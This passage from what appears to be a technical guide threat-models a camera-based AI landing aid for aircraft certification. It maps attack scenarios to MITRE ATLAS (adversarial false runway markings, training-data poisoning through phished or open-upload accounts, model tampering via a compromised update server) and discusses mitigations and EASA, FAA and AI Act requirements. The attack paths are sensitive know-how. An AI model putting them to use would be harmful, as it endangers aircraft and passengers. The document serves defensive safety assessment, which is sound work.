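| False markings | Obtain the object or light | Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | Demonstrated | None |
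| | Put it in the camera's view | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Demonstrated | None |
| | Mislead the network | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized | None |
| Corrupted flight data | Trick an employee into revealing a password | Phishing (AML.T0052) | Realized | Phishing (T1566) |
| | Use the employee's account | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Realized | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| | Change what the manufacturer receives | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Realized | None |
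| | Corrupt the next version | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | None |
| Altered model | Break into the update server | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Realized | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| | Change the network's parameters | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Demonstrated | None |
| | Deliver the file to aircraft | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Realized | None |

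The three ATT&CK identifiers should still be valid, because MITRE lists no withdrawn enterprise techniques in version 20, released in October 2026. The ATLAS entry for AML.T0010.002 still uses Training Data Poisoning's old name, "Poison Training Data".

The last row is a loose match. MITRE's entry is mainly about developers who download an open-source model and adapt it, whereas here an aircraft receives a bad file from its own airline. The team should record the mismatch so that a reviewer doesn't take the "Realized" grade as evidence that someone has attacked an aircraft this way.

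Pai's definition of a network's failure probability helps to separate the scenarios. For a network *f*,

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. P(x) is the probability that *x* occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network *f* gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. False markings leave the network unchanged but make some of the images it gets wrong far more common. Corrupted data and an altered model change *f*. A failure rate measured on ordinary images before the attack therefore doesn't apply to any of the three scenarios.

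### Rating the scenarios

The team rates each scenario's feasibility as low, moderate or high, according to its hardest step. If a scenario would have a major effect, the team may accept it only if its feasibility is low. At this stage, one airline supplies all the recordings.

| Rank | Scenario | Feasibility | Reason | Aircraft affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered model | Moderate | AI-assisted intrusion has made the server easier to reach, and the attacker finds a genuine model there to work from. The altered version must still behave normally until an approach. | The airline's whole fleet |
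| 2 | False markings | Moderate | The attacker needs no account or inside knowledge, only a place in the camera's view. The markings must still mislead the network in real light and at changing distances. | Those approaching one runway |
| 3 | Corrupted flight data | Low | The attacker needs the airline's account, up to a year's patience, and false recordings that pass the manufacturer's checks. | All those with the new version that use the chosen airport |

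The altered model ranks above the false markings because it could affect more aircraft. The severity class cannot show this difference, since it describes the effect on a single aircraft.

The eight-out-of-twelve rule does not justify a lower rating for false markings, because it works well only against isolated errors. If each image had an independent 10% chance of producing the same wrong position, at least eight of twelve would do so only about three times in a million. But a marking beside the runway appears in all twelve images. As Pai points out, a network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, and consecutive images of one marking are very similar. If the marking misleads the network in one image, it may well do so in all twelve.

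The team has little confidence in the rating for false markings because Theau and Ducoffe's runway tests varied the camera's roll and the contrast, not the objects on the ground. Lights at night are probably the best thing to test first. Paul and colleagues report a test loss of 15.7 on night images for a network trained in all conditions, against 2.7 to 3.7 for morning, afternoon and overcast images. That loss measures errors without an attacker, so it doesn't prove that lights would fool the network, but the network is already less accurate at night and so has a smaller margin for error.

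### Letting more people contribute flight data

Suppose the manufacturer wants recordings from more airports and lets any aircraft operator upload them through a public website. The attacker can then register an account (Establish Accounts, AML.T0021, linked to ATT&CK's T1585) instead of phishing for a password and using a stolen account, which removes the hardest step in the scenario.

Someone who contributes only a few recordings could also have a large influence on the data for one airport. If the training set contains recordings of 50,000 approaches, only 40 of them to a particular small airport, adding ten false recordings for that airport would make them about 0.02% of the whole set but 20% of the airport's recordings. The network's average test score would barely change.

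| Scenario | One contributing airline | Open uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted flight data | Low, ranked third | High, ranked first |
| Altered model | Moderate, ranked first | Moderate, ranked second |
| False markings | Moderate, ranked second | Moderate, ranked third |

Nobody has measured how far those ten recordings would shift the network's estimates, so the high rating is provisional. Accepting only operators with verified identities might lower it to moderate, because an attacker would again need a genuine operator's account or cooperation.

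Nothing on the aircraft has changed, and a data department that has never seen the threat model could decide to open the uploads. Whoever runs the upload programme therefore needs to know that the ranking depends on who can contribute. In this example, the manufacturer opens the uploads and the team plans its safeguards accordingly.

### Safeguards and tests

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, is little help to the team. Its pages for two of the techniques involved, *Physical Environment Access* and *Manipulate AI Model*, do not yet link to anything from which the team could derive a countermeasure. The team has to start from the mitigations in ATLAS, some of which suit an aircraft badly. For example, MITRE recommends considering whether to run models in the cloud, where attackers have less access to them (AML.M0017), but a landing aid that relied on the cloud would fail whenever it lost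 its data link.

**False markings.** The team compares the camera's estimate with a different kind of sensor, a mitigation MITRE calls Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion (AML.M0009). The aircraft already has a satellite-navigation receiver, so the cross-check withdraws the camera's guidance if the receiver's position and the camera's differ by more than 30 metres. The team decides against adding a second network (AML.M0006) because it would look at the same markings through the same camera.

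That limit is too loose close to the ground. The edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is 22.5 metres from the centre line, so a 25-metre error would pass the cross-check and still guide the aircraft towards a point off the runway. The team reduces the limit to 15 metres for the last part of the approach.

To test the cross-check, crews fly approaches in a simulator with false markings and lights, starting with night approaches. Test pilots then repeat the most successful attacks at a closed airfield. In its ATLAS entry on red teams (AML.M0035, added in July 2026), MITRE recommends measuring the effect on the AI and the effect on the whole system separately. Here the testers record both the error in the estimated position and how often a crew follows the wrong guidance far enough to need a late correction.

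To guard against corrupted flight data, the manufacturer verifies each operator's identity, keeps a record of where every recording came from and who has changed it (AML.M0025), and limits any one operator to 5% of the recordings for an airport. At an airport with 50 recordings, the limit allows each operator two. Without the identity check, one person could get round the limit by opening several accounts. The manufacturer also removes suspicious recordings (AML.M0007) and tests every new version airport by airport, on approaches that its own aircraft flew (AML.M0008).

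Reviewers need good background information to spot a suspicious recording. Sridhar and colleagues found that some of their detector's images had no details of lighting or weather. Without such details, a reviewer could have trouble telling a false recording from a genuine one made in unusual conditions.

A separate team adds 60 false recordings to a copy of the incoming data and counts how many get through. Even if the checks catch all 60, the upper 95% confidence limit on their miss rate is about 5%. The team then deliberately lets some false recordings into an experimental version and measures how far its estimates move at the affected airport. The result will either support the provisional high rating or give a reason to lower it.

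**Altered model.** The manufacturer signs each model after its quality team has approved it, and the aircraft accepts only models with that signature (AML.M0013). The airline's server now only passes files on, so an attacker who controls it can delay an update but cannot forge one. MITRE also recommends verifying a checksum, a short value calculated from a file and used to detect changes to it (AML.M0014). A checksum alone would not be enough, because an attacker who controls the server could replace it along with the file.

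The signature has to cover everything that affects the estimate, including the software that crops the images and the settings of the input filter. In July 2026 MITRE extended its description of Manipulate AI Model to include components bundled with a model. The testers therefore try to load four packages:

1. a network with altered parameters;
2. an approved network with altered filter settings;
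3. a package that carries only the airline server's signature;
4. an old approved version that nobody has authorised for reinstallation.

The aircraft should refuse all four.

### The remaining risk and who accepts it

If the safeguards pass their tests, the team can reduce all three ratings to low. It still has to describe what could go wrong and find someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk.

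| Scenario | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| False markings | Errors too small for the cross-check to detect, which the pilot has to notice | The manufacturer's head of airworthiness for the design; the airline's head of flight operations for the 500-foot rule |
| Corrupted flight data | Subtle false recordings from several verified operators working together | The manufacturer's chief engineer, who can stop a release |
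| Altered model | A stolen signing key, or an employee who misuses it | The manufacturer's head of product security, with the chief engineer |

The analysts who rated the scenarios should not accept the risk, and neither should the manager of the upload programme, who has a reason to want more data. A regulator may still reject a risk that the manufacturer is willing to accept.

### A hazard that ATLAS does not contain

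The cross-check protects the pilot against false markings, but it adds an interface that was not on the original map. The satellite-navigation receiver can now switch off the camera's guidance.

Suppose interference moves the satellite position 200 metres to the left during an approach, while the camera's estimate is correct to within three metres. The two positions differ by far more than the limit, so the cross-check withdraws the camera's correct guidance. The airport has no instrument landing system, and the pilot's remaining navigation display uses the false satellite position.

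An analyst would probably not find this problem in ATLAS. The closest entry may be Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031), in which an attacker feeds a model adversarial inputs until people lose confidence in it. Here, though, the network receives genuine images and gives the right answer. Neither *f* nor P(x) in Pai's formula has changed, so the network's failure probability is the same. An analyst using Habler and colleagues' aviation matrix would find satellite spoofing, but not its effect on a camera that works correctly.

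Analysts using STPA-Sec find the hazard because they treat the cross-check's decision as a control action and consider how that action could be unsafe, whether or not the network is at fault.

| How "withdraw the camera's guidance" could be unsafe | When it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cross-check does not do it when it should | False markings cause an error within the limit | The pilot sees a wrong position |
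| The cross-check does it when it should not | The camera is right and the satellite position is false | The pilot loses correct guidance and may trust a false position |
| The cross-check does it too late | The positions drift apart slowly | Guidance disappears when the aircraft is already low |
| The cross-check keeps it withdrawn for too long | The satellite position recovers but the guidance does not return | The pilot has less help than the aircraft could provide |

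The hazard is in the second row. A conventional hazard assessment could also find it by asking, as Paul and colleagues do, what happens if each function is lost or malfunctions undetected, but only if someone has listed the cross-check as a function. An attack tree with "mislead the camera" at the top would have no branch for this hazard.

This hazard deserves a higher feasibility rating than the three scenarios had after their safeguards, because interference with satellite navigation is already common. Its severity is uncertain because the original classification of major assumed that the aid would fail on its own, not while another display was misleading the pilot. The safety engineers have to classify this combination separately, and it could be worse than major.

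With two sources, the cross-check can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which source is wrong. The team therefore adds the aircraft's inertial sensors, which measure movement without outside signals. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres sideways while the inertial sensors and the camera show steady flight, the aid keeps using the camera's guidance and warns the pilot about satellite navigation.

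If the satellite position was already false when the runway came into view, the inertial sensors cannot show whether the camera or satellite position is wrong, because there is no jump to detect. The aircraft should then remove both positions from the display, and the crew should abandon the approach unless they can see the runway. The remaining risk is that crews will abandon more approaches in areas with interference. The airline's head of flight operations is the natural person to accept that risk, since the airline decides where to use the aid.

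Testers can replay recorded approaches with correct images and false satellite positions, some that jump suddenly and some that are false from the start, and count how often correct guidance disappears. They also have to repeat the tests with false markings, because a rule that relies on the camera more often may let through more of the camera's errors.

As with the traffic monitor, the same interference can also corrupt retraining, here by giving correct images false satellite positions as labels. If the manufacturer discarded every recording on which the camera and satellite positions differed, it would also lose the approaches on which the camera was wrong. Someone therefore has to check those recordings against another source, such as air traffic control's radar tracks, before deciding which to keep.

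## Presenting the threat model for certification

The landing-aid team now has a map, ratings, test results and a list of remaining risks. Before an airline can use the aid, the manufacturer has to present this work to a regulator, EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States. Both agencies already expect manufacturers to deal with deliberate attacks, but under standards written for conventional software. A standard for learned models is close to publication, but it excludes security. The manufacturer therefore has to build its case from several documents, some of them unfinished.

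### The European requirement

Paragraph CS 25.1319 of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes requires manufacturers to protect equipment, systems and networks against *intentional unauthorised electronic interactions* that could endanger the aeroplane. Manufacturers must show that they have identified and assessed the risks and reduced them where necessary. They must also give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. EASA introduced the paragraph through a 2020 decision that also covered rotorcraft.

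The paragraph contains no list of attacks and no numerical target. In its guidance, AMC 20-42, EASA recognises DO-326A/ED-202A and DO-356A/ED-203A as acceptable means of compliance. Each standard has two numbers because RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, both publish it. A manufacturer can propose another method but must persuade EASA that it is good enough.

The word "electronic" also makes it unclear whether the FAA's proposed rule covers attacks through a camera. Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), a law firm's summary of the rule, quotes a definition that requires someone to access, use, disrupt or modify information or aircraft system interfaces without authorisation. The altered model and the corrupted flight data clearly fit this definition. A painted runway probably does not, although the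 camera is arguably an interface.

The team should put the false markings in both the security risk assessment and the safety assessment, because a misleading scene is a hazard whether or not anybody intended it. If the scenario appears in neither document, the security and safety reviewers may each assume the other group has dealt with it.

### The steps in DO-326A and DO-356A

DO-326A (2014) describes the process, and DO-356A (2018) describes methods for carrying it out. The table lists the main steps in simplified form, with the material the landing-aid team could use for each.

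| Step | What the manufacturer produces | Landing-aid material |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A description of the security work for the regulator to accept | A statement that the work includes retraining data |
| Scope | The assets, the boundary around them and the assumptions about everything outside it | The map of seven interfaces |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Attack scenarios, each with a severity and a level of threat | The three scenarios and their first ratings |
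| Architecture and measures | The protections and the requirements they must meet | The cross-check, the manufacturer's signature and the limit on uploads |
| Verification | Evidence that the protections work | The simulator approaches, the 60 false recordings and the four forbidden packages |
| Final risk assessment | Ratings with the protections in place | The reduced ratings, and the new hazard that the cross-check created |
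| Summary | A statement of compliance, with any open problems | The remaining risks and the people who accept them |

Manufacturers do this work for the whole aircraft as well as for each system, because a weakness that is harmless in one system may give an attacker a way into another. The process is iterative. The landing-aid team's cross-check created a new hazard, so the team had to revisit the scope and reassess the risks.

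The *security assurance level* (SAL) sets how rigorously developers must build and check a protection. It is like the development assurance level (DAL), but for measures against deliberate attack. SAL 3 is for protections against the most severe effects. A protection needs its own level because mistakes in building it can make it fail. For example, if a programmer forgets to include one type of file in the landing aid's signature check, an attacker can use that type to load an altered model, even though the cryptography is sound.

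Some evidence comes from *refutation*, in which testers try to disprove the claim that a protection works. They might attempt to break in, or feed the software large numbers of malformed files. Trying to load the four packages that the aircraft should refuse is a small refutation test.

These methods suit the signature check well, because reviewers can read its code and testers can attack it. Neither standard defines an equivalent level of rigour for 50,000 recorded approaches. A team could inspect every recording, a random sample or only those from unfamiliar operators, and each choice could be defensible.

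### The American rule

A rule the FAA proposed in August 2024 would add comparable requirements for transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers. According to Jones Day, the FAA Administrator would decide whether applicants had done enough to assess and mitigate the risks.

American manufacturers had expected a final rule in 2024, but the FAA had still not completed it by June 2026. The agency continues to issue *special conditions*, which are additional requirements for a particular design with features that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover. For example, the FAA's *Special Conditions* address protection from unauthorised external access for a digital systems architecture that Universal Avionics wanted to install on certain existing airliners.

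Special conditions can be narrower than the proposed rule. In June 2026, the FAA announced a set that Chemical Facility Security News describes as less extensive and inclusive than the rule. A manufacturer can probably use most of the same threat model in Europe and the United States, but it must check the conditions for its own design before assuming that one submission will satisfy both agencies.

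### Part-IS and the organisations behind the aircraft

An attacker who corrupts training data may never touch an aircraft. The offices and servers where this could happen come under a separate set of EU rules, known as Part-IS, which apply to organisations:

- Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airports. It became applicable on 16 October 2025.
- Regulation 2023/203 covers aircraft operators, maintenance organisations and training organisations, among others. It became applicable on 22 February 2026, according to EASA's announcement of its answers to common questions.

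Each organisation must run an *information security management system*. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) defines this as a systematic way to establish, operate, review and continuously improve an organisation's information security so that the organisation can meet its operational and safety objectives. In practice, the organisation assesses and treats the risks to its own systems, responds to incidents and keeps records for its aviation authority to inspect. EASA also publishes non-binding guidance on managing these risks.

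For the landing aid, the manufacturer's store of flight recordings would come under Regulation 2022/1645 and the airline's update server under Regulation 2023/203. A labelling contractor without an aviation approval would come under neither, so the manufacturer would have to impose security requirements on it by contract.

Part-IS clearly requires the manufacturer to consider a break-in at the upload website. It is less helpful when a genuine operator logs in normally and uploads false recordings, because the website's security may be working as designed. The people who run the security management system therefore need help from people who understand the recordings.

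### The industry association's warning

In February 2024, a cybersecurity group at the Aerospace Industries Association, the main trade association for US aerospace manufacturers, considered whether existing standards could protect a learned model. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), by specialists at GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, concludes that the standards might help secure the software on the aircraft but are not enough to protect the aircraft completely. Risk also comes from the training data and from the environment in which developers build the model.

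They found that current guidance "does not provide any protection against data poisoning", and they found nothing in it on two other kinds of attack. In what they call a *model logic threat*, an attacker extracts a deployed model and studies it to influence future training. In *model bypassing*, an attacker creates conditions in which the system does not use the model. The landing aid has a similar weakness, because a false satellite position can make the cross-check discard the camera's correct result.

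The finding on poisoning is a little too strong if it means that a team following DO-326A cannot deal with the problem, since the landing-aid team did so by including the flight recordings in its scope. But another team could follow the same steps, limit its scope to the aircraft and never consider the recordings. Part-IS has since made it harder to ignore intrusions into a design office, though it contains no guidance for manufacturers on recognising a false recording.

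The association's list is also incomplete. It does not discuss evasion by name, so a team that relied on the paper to identify every gap in the standards could overlook the false markings.

Two further gaps concern ground-based work. DO-278A, the standard for air traffic management software, had no equivalent security standard. The second gap would arise if a learned system took over a task that a licensed person does now. Regulators rely on that person's training and licence, so there may be no certified software whose security requirements the system could inherit.

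The Aerospace Industries Association urged the committee writing aviation's first machine-learning standard to include security in the first issue. It warned that without such guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, in which case regulators could not approve them. The association's members had a commercial interest in an agreed route to approval, but their experience of preparing applications makes the warning more credible.

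It proposed assurance levels for the aspects of a system unique to machine learning, including the protection of training data. The landing-aid team might eventually use such levels to decide how thoroughly to check 50,000 recordings.

### What happened to the first machine-learning standard

The joint committee of SAE International's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114 has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. Its standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to fill the gap that learned models leave in conventional software assurance. The unit of assurance is the *machine-learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run.

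At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the committee presented the seventh draft. The slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), still listed information security as out of scope, along with human factors, eighteen months after the trade association's appeal. But in July, WG-114 had approved a security subgroup, SG 9, which planned to look for gaps in existing guidance and consult EASA, the FAA and other standards committees.

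Work on the main standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August until mid-September. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026.

In early December 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 and a separate report on information security concerns as drafts, both with a target date of 31 December. The group next meets on 7 December, so either date could slip. Judging by its title, the security report assesses concerns, and it may describe problems without setting requirements that an applicant can meet.

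The first issue's limited scope indirectly reduces some security risks. It covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, so an attacker cannot gradually retrain a model through its inputs during flights but could still poison the next version.

The standard also covers only models up to DAL C, which limits the harm that a compromised model could cause. Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system, designed for DAL A, would be too critical for the standard to cover. The landing aid is just within the limit because its engineers classed both original hazards as major.

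The threat model could put the aid above that limit. The engineers have not yet classified the case in which interference removes the camera's correct guidance while another display shows a false position. If they class it as hazardous, the aid may need a higher DAL. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides apply the limit to each item's assigned level, so the manufacturer might be able to keep the machine-learning model at DAL C by adding independent protection. Otherwise, it could not use ED-324 and would have to agree another approach with the regulator.

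According to the slides, ED-324 treats failures of supporting hardware, such as sensors and data links, as random. This is reasonable for a camera that breaks, but it does not cover someone putting false information in view of a working camera. The manufacturer therefore still needs the security risk assessment, even if it meets every objective in ED-324.

### The security objectives in EASA's concept paper

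EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024, a month after the trade association's warning. Level 1 systems assist people, as the landing aid does, and Level 2 systems work with them as part of a team. EASA sets three objectives for information security:

- **IS-01:** identify the security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system and its datasets, including threats specific to AI.
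- **IS-02:** document how to mitigate the AI-specific risks.
- **IS-03:** show that the chosen security controls reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

EASA names datasets in IS-01, so a team cannot draw its boundary around the aircraft alone. EASA also suggests three kinds of attack to consider. The last column gives the nearest ATLAS entries, which EASA does not supply.

| Attack | EASA's description | Landing-aid scenario | Nearest ATLAS entry |
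|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small changes to the input cause large changes in the output | False markings | Evade AI Model |
| Poisoning | Altered data changes the model's behaviour in a direction the attacker chose | Corrupted flight data | AML.T0020 (Training Data Poisoning; "Poison Training Data" in older releases) |
| Oracle | An attacker studies the model by sending it crafted inputs and observing the answers | None | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |

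A reviewer who reads EASA's description of evasion literally could accept a test that altered only a few pixels, so the team should state that its analysis also covers large, visible objects, such as a false runway.

The team also has to explain why it left out the oracle scenario. Someone could buy a used landing aid and experiment with it on a workbench, as Teso did with flight-management components from eBay, so the team may not be able to justify the omission by arguing that nobody outside the aircraft can query the network. What the buyer learned could help them design the false markings, so the oracle attack is a possible first step in the existing false-markings scenario.

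None of the three descriptions quite fits the altered-model scenario, in which an attacker changes the finished model file without touching any training data. The team should still include this attack in the conventional part of the risk assessment. It was the highest-ranked scenario before the manufacturer opened its uploads.

For IS-03, EASA expects a combination of analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing. It mentions STRIP as one technique for detecting poisoning. Testers overlay an input with various other images and see how much the model's answers vary. The answers usually change for a normal input, but a backdoor's trigger may keep producing the same answer.

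STRIP would probably be a poor test for the corrupted flight data. It was designed for classifiers, but the landing aid estimates a position. The false recordings also need no special patch as a trigger to affect approaches to one airport. Testing the new version on protected recordings from each airport would address that scenario more directly.

EASA acknowledges that no protection for machine learning has proved effective in every case, and warns that such protection may deteriorate faster than protection for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to make the system fail safely under unforeseen attacks. This is a reason to keep the landing aid's 500-foot rule and the ability to remove guidance from the display, even if the manufacturer's defences pass every test.

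The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in a *Certification Review Item*, a document that records how an applicant and the agency will handle a particular issue in a project. The paper also contains a worked example of a visual landing guidance system, which the landing-aid team could compare with its own.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is now developing regulations from this guidance under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set out a general framework first and then adaptations for particular parts of aviation. EASA intends to amend Part-IS, but its list of rules to amend includes only Regulation 2023/203, which covers operators and maintenance organisations. It omits Regulation 2022/1645, which covers the design organisations where developers normally train a model. The omission may be accidental, but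 a manufacturer should check whether it persists in later proposals.

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations reported in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* that a second proposal, to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, would follow in 2026.

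Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to comments on its first proposal six months after they closed in March 2026, and that the second proposal was still to come. Ryan names AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the first proposal's main subjects but does not list security separately, so applicants will have to look for it within AI assurance and in the existing airworthiness rules.

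On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. These additions do not apply to the landing aid, so Issue 2 remains the more useful reference for it.

### Questions to expect from the regulator

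In September 2026, EASA suggested questions for aviation authorities in a paper for a conference of their directors in Kuala Lumpur. Several are directly relevant to a threat model, though only one mentions cyber threats. EASA (2026) suggests asking how developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and how an operator would detect cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An authority should also decide what test evidence and audit access it needs, and which parts require independent assessment.

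The landing-aid team could answer the dataset question with its records of each recording's source. Its answer on detection after deployment would be weaker, because the team planned checks before each release but did not say how an airline would notice a corrupted version that had passed them. The airline could report every approach on which the pilot had to correct a large error, and the manufacturer could look for clusters of these reports at one airport.

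The paper also discusses AI tools that organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified, with effort in proportion to the risk. A manufacturer that lets an AI agent prepare training recordings should therefore be ready to show who checks the agent's work.

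EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in certification. For the landing aid, the most useful topics would be the boundary of the threat model and the treatment of false markings. Both could change the amount of testing needed, and discovering a disagreement after the flight trials would be expensive.

### Article 15 of the AI Act and its draft standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where relevant, providers must take suitable measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

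For aircraft, these requirements take effect through aviation law. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the first attempt to do this. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from a European project on trustworthy AI, reports that new AI Act rules apply from 2 December 2026. Applicants should therefore check any date or obligation taken from an older summary.

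The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, *prEN 18282*, to support Article 15(5). The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the European Commission cites the final standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An aircraft manufacturer must still satisfy EASA's rules, but it can use the draft as a checklist.

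The procedure starts with the system's assets and circumstances. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate clauses for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15. Applied to the corrupted flight data, they might look like this:

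| Type of measure | For the landing aid | In the team's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Verify operators' identities and limit their share of the recordings | Yes |
| Detect | Remove suspicious recordings and test each airport separately | Yes |
| Respond | Tell airlines to stop using the aid at an affected airport | No |
| Resolve | Remove the false recordings and retrain the network | Partly; the records of origin would help |
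| Control | Limit the effect while airlines wait for a new version | Partly; the cross-check and the pilot would help |

The missing response is a practical problem. If the manufacturer discovers the attack in June, it needs a way to disable the aid at one airport before the next yearly release. Restoring the previous version could help if that version is free of the false recordings.

CEN-CENELEC also include poisoning tests, adversarial tests and tests that combine several attacks. Testers must state what they assume the attacker knows and set acceptance criteria. These clauses cover much of what DO-356A's methods lack for a learned model.

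The aviation standards cover the airline's server well but the training data poorly. The draft prEN 18282 does roughly the reverse, because it excludes conventional computer security. A team could combine them, but it has to decide where to put attacks that fall under both. The altered-model attack, for example, begins with a conventional break-in and ends with what the draft calls model poisoning.

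The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a *small* perturbation, which would exclude a large false runway. It defines *model evasion* more broadly, as any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so the landing-aid team should use that term for its false markings.

### Which attack catalogue to cite

CS 25.1319 does not prescribe an attack catalogue. DO-326A and DO-356A predate ATLAS, which MITRE started in 2020. The Aerospace Industries Association named Microsoft's classification of machine-learning vulnerabilities and the OWASP lists as possible material for future guidance, but did not mention ATLAS.

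EASA's security objectives refer applicants to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a December 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EASA uses one of the report's tables as a list of possible threats and another as a source of security controls. EASA's information security section does not mention ATLAS. EASA based its rulemaking on Issue 2, so ENISA's list is also the most likely reference for the resulting rules, though the final text could differ. The scope and definitions of prEN 18282 follow the AI Act's five categories and borrow terms from ISO standards, also without mentioning ATLAS.

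A manufacturer should often still use ATLAS, because ENISA's list is five years old and MITRE updates ATLAS every month. The simplest approach is to organise the submission by ENISA's categories and put the ATLAS identifiers and release number beside each scenario. A reviewer can then check coverage against the list that EASA recommends, and the security team can look up newer examples. Complete coverage of either list may not be adequate evidence of safety.

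### Cars and medical devices

Car manufacturers start from a more prescriptive set of rules, UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can obtain approval for a new type of vehicle. It must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment of that vehicle type, covering every threat listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documents and tests a sample of the protections.

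Annex 5 covers servers, communications, software updates, external connections, and the vehicle's data and code. It mentions false satellite-navigation messages but has no specific entry for poisoned training data or adversarial road signs. A manufacturer has to include those under "any other relevant risk", so their treatment depends on what its engineers and reviewers know.

Manufacturers commonly follow the method in ISO/SAE 21434. They identify assets and possible damage, describe threats and attack paths, rate feasibility and impact, and decide how to treat each risk. They rate harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy separately, so they do not have to rank a serious privacy problem against an injury on one scale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a threat model before sale.

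In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturer's security evidence before a connected medical device goes on sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets requirements for "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers include a threat model in their submissions.

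The FDA has gone further than car regulators in naming attacks on learned models. According to HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the agency's guidance covers risks including data poisoning, model theft, model evasion, data leakage, manipulation of a model's bias and performance drift. Drift can happen without an attacker when patients or equipment change, so a manufacturer that finds its model getting worse has to investigate both attacks and these changes. HLC points to AAMI CR515:2025 for more detailed guidance on threat modelling for devices that use machine learning.

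| Product | Who produces the threat model | Threat list | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes, EU | The manufacturer | None in CS 25.1319; ENISA's list in the concept paper | EASA |
| Large aeroplanes, US | The manufacturer or another applicant, such as an equipment supplier | No standard list of attacks on learned models | The FAA |
| Cars under UN Regulation 155 | The manufacturer | Annex 5, plus any other relevant risk | A national approval authority or its technical service |
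| Connected medical devices, US | The manufacturer | AI risks named in FDA guidance | The FDA |

A company that supplies camera models to both aircraft and car manufacturers can reuse its attack descriptions and some of its test results, but its customers still have to provide the severity ratings and the assumptions about drivers or pilots. An Annex 5 checklist would also be a poor substitute for an aviation threat model, because it has no entry for the case where a pilot has 4.2 seconds to notice that the display shows the runway in the wrong place.

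## Judging whether a threat model is adequate evidence of safety

A manufacturer that has worked through ATLAS entry by entry may tell the regulator that it considered every catalogued attack, so the system is secure enough. That conclusion follows only if five other statements are true:

1. The catalogue contains every kind of attack that matters for this system.
2. The analysts correctly decided which entries apply.
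3. They rated the resulting scenarios soundly.
4. Their tests would have exposed a safeguard that does not work.
5. All of this will remain true for as long as the aircraft fly.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five statements. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere between 50% and 90%. Nobody can measure confidence this precisely, but a case that depends on all five statements can be weak even when each one is fairly well supported.

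### Testing each step

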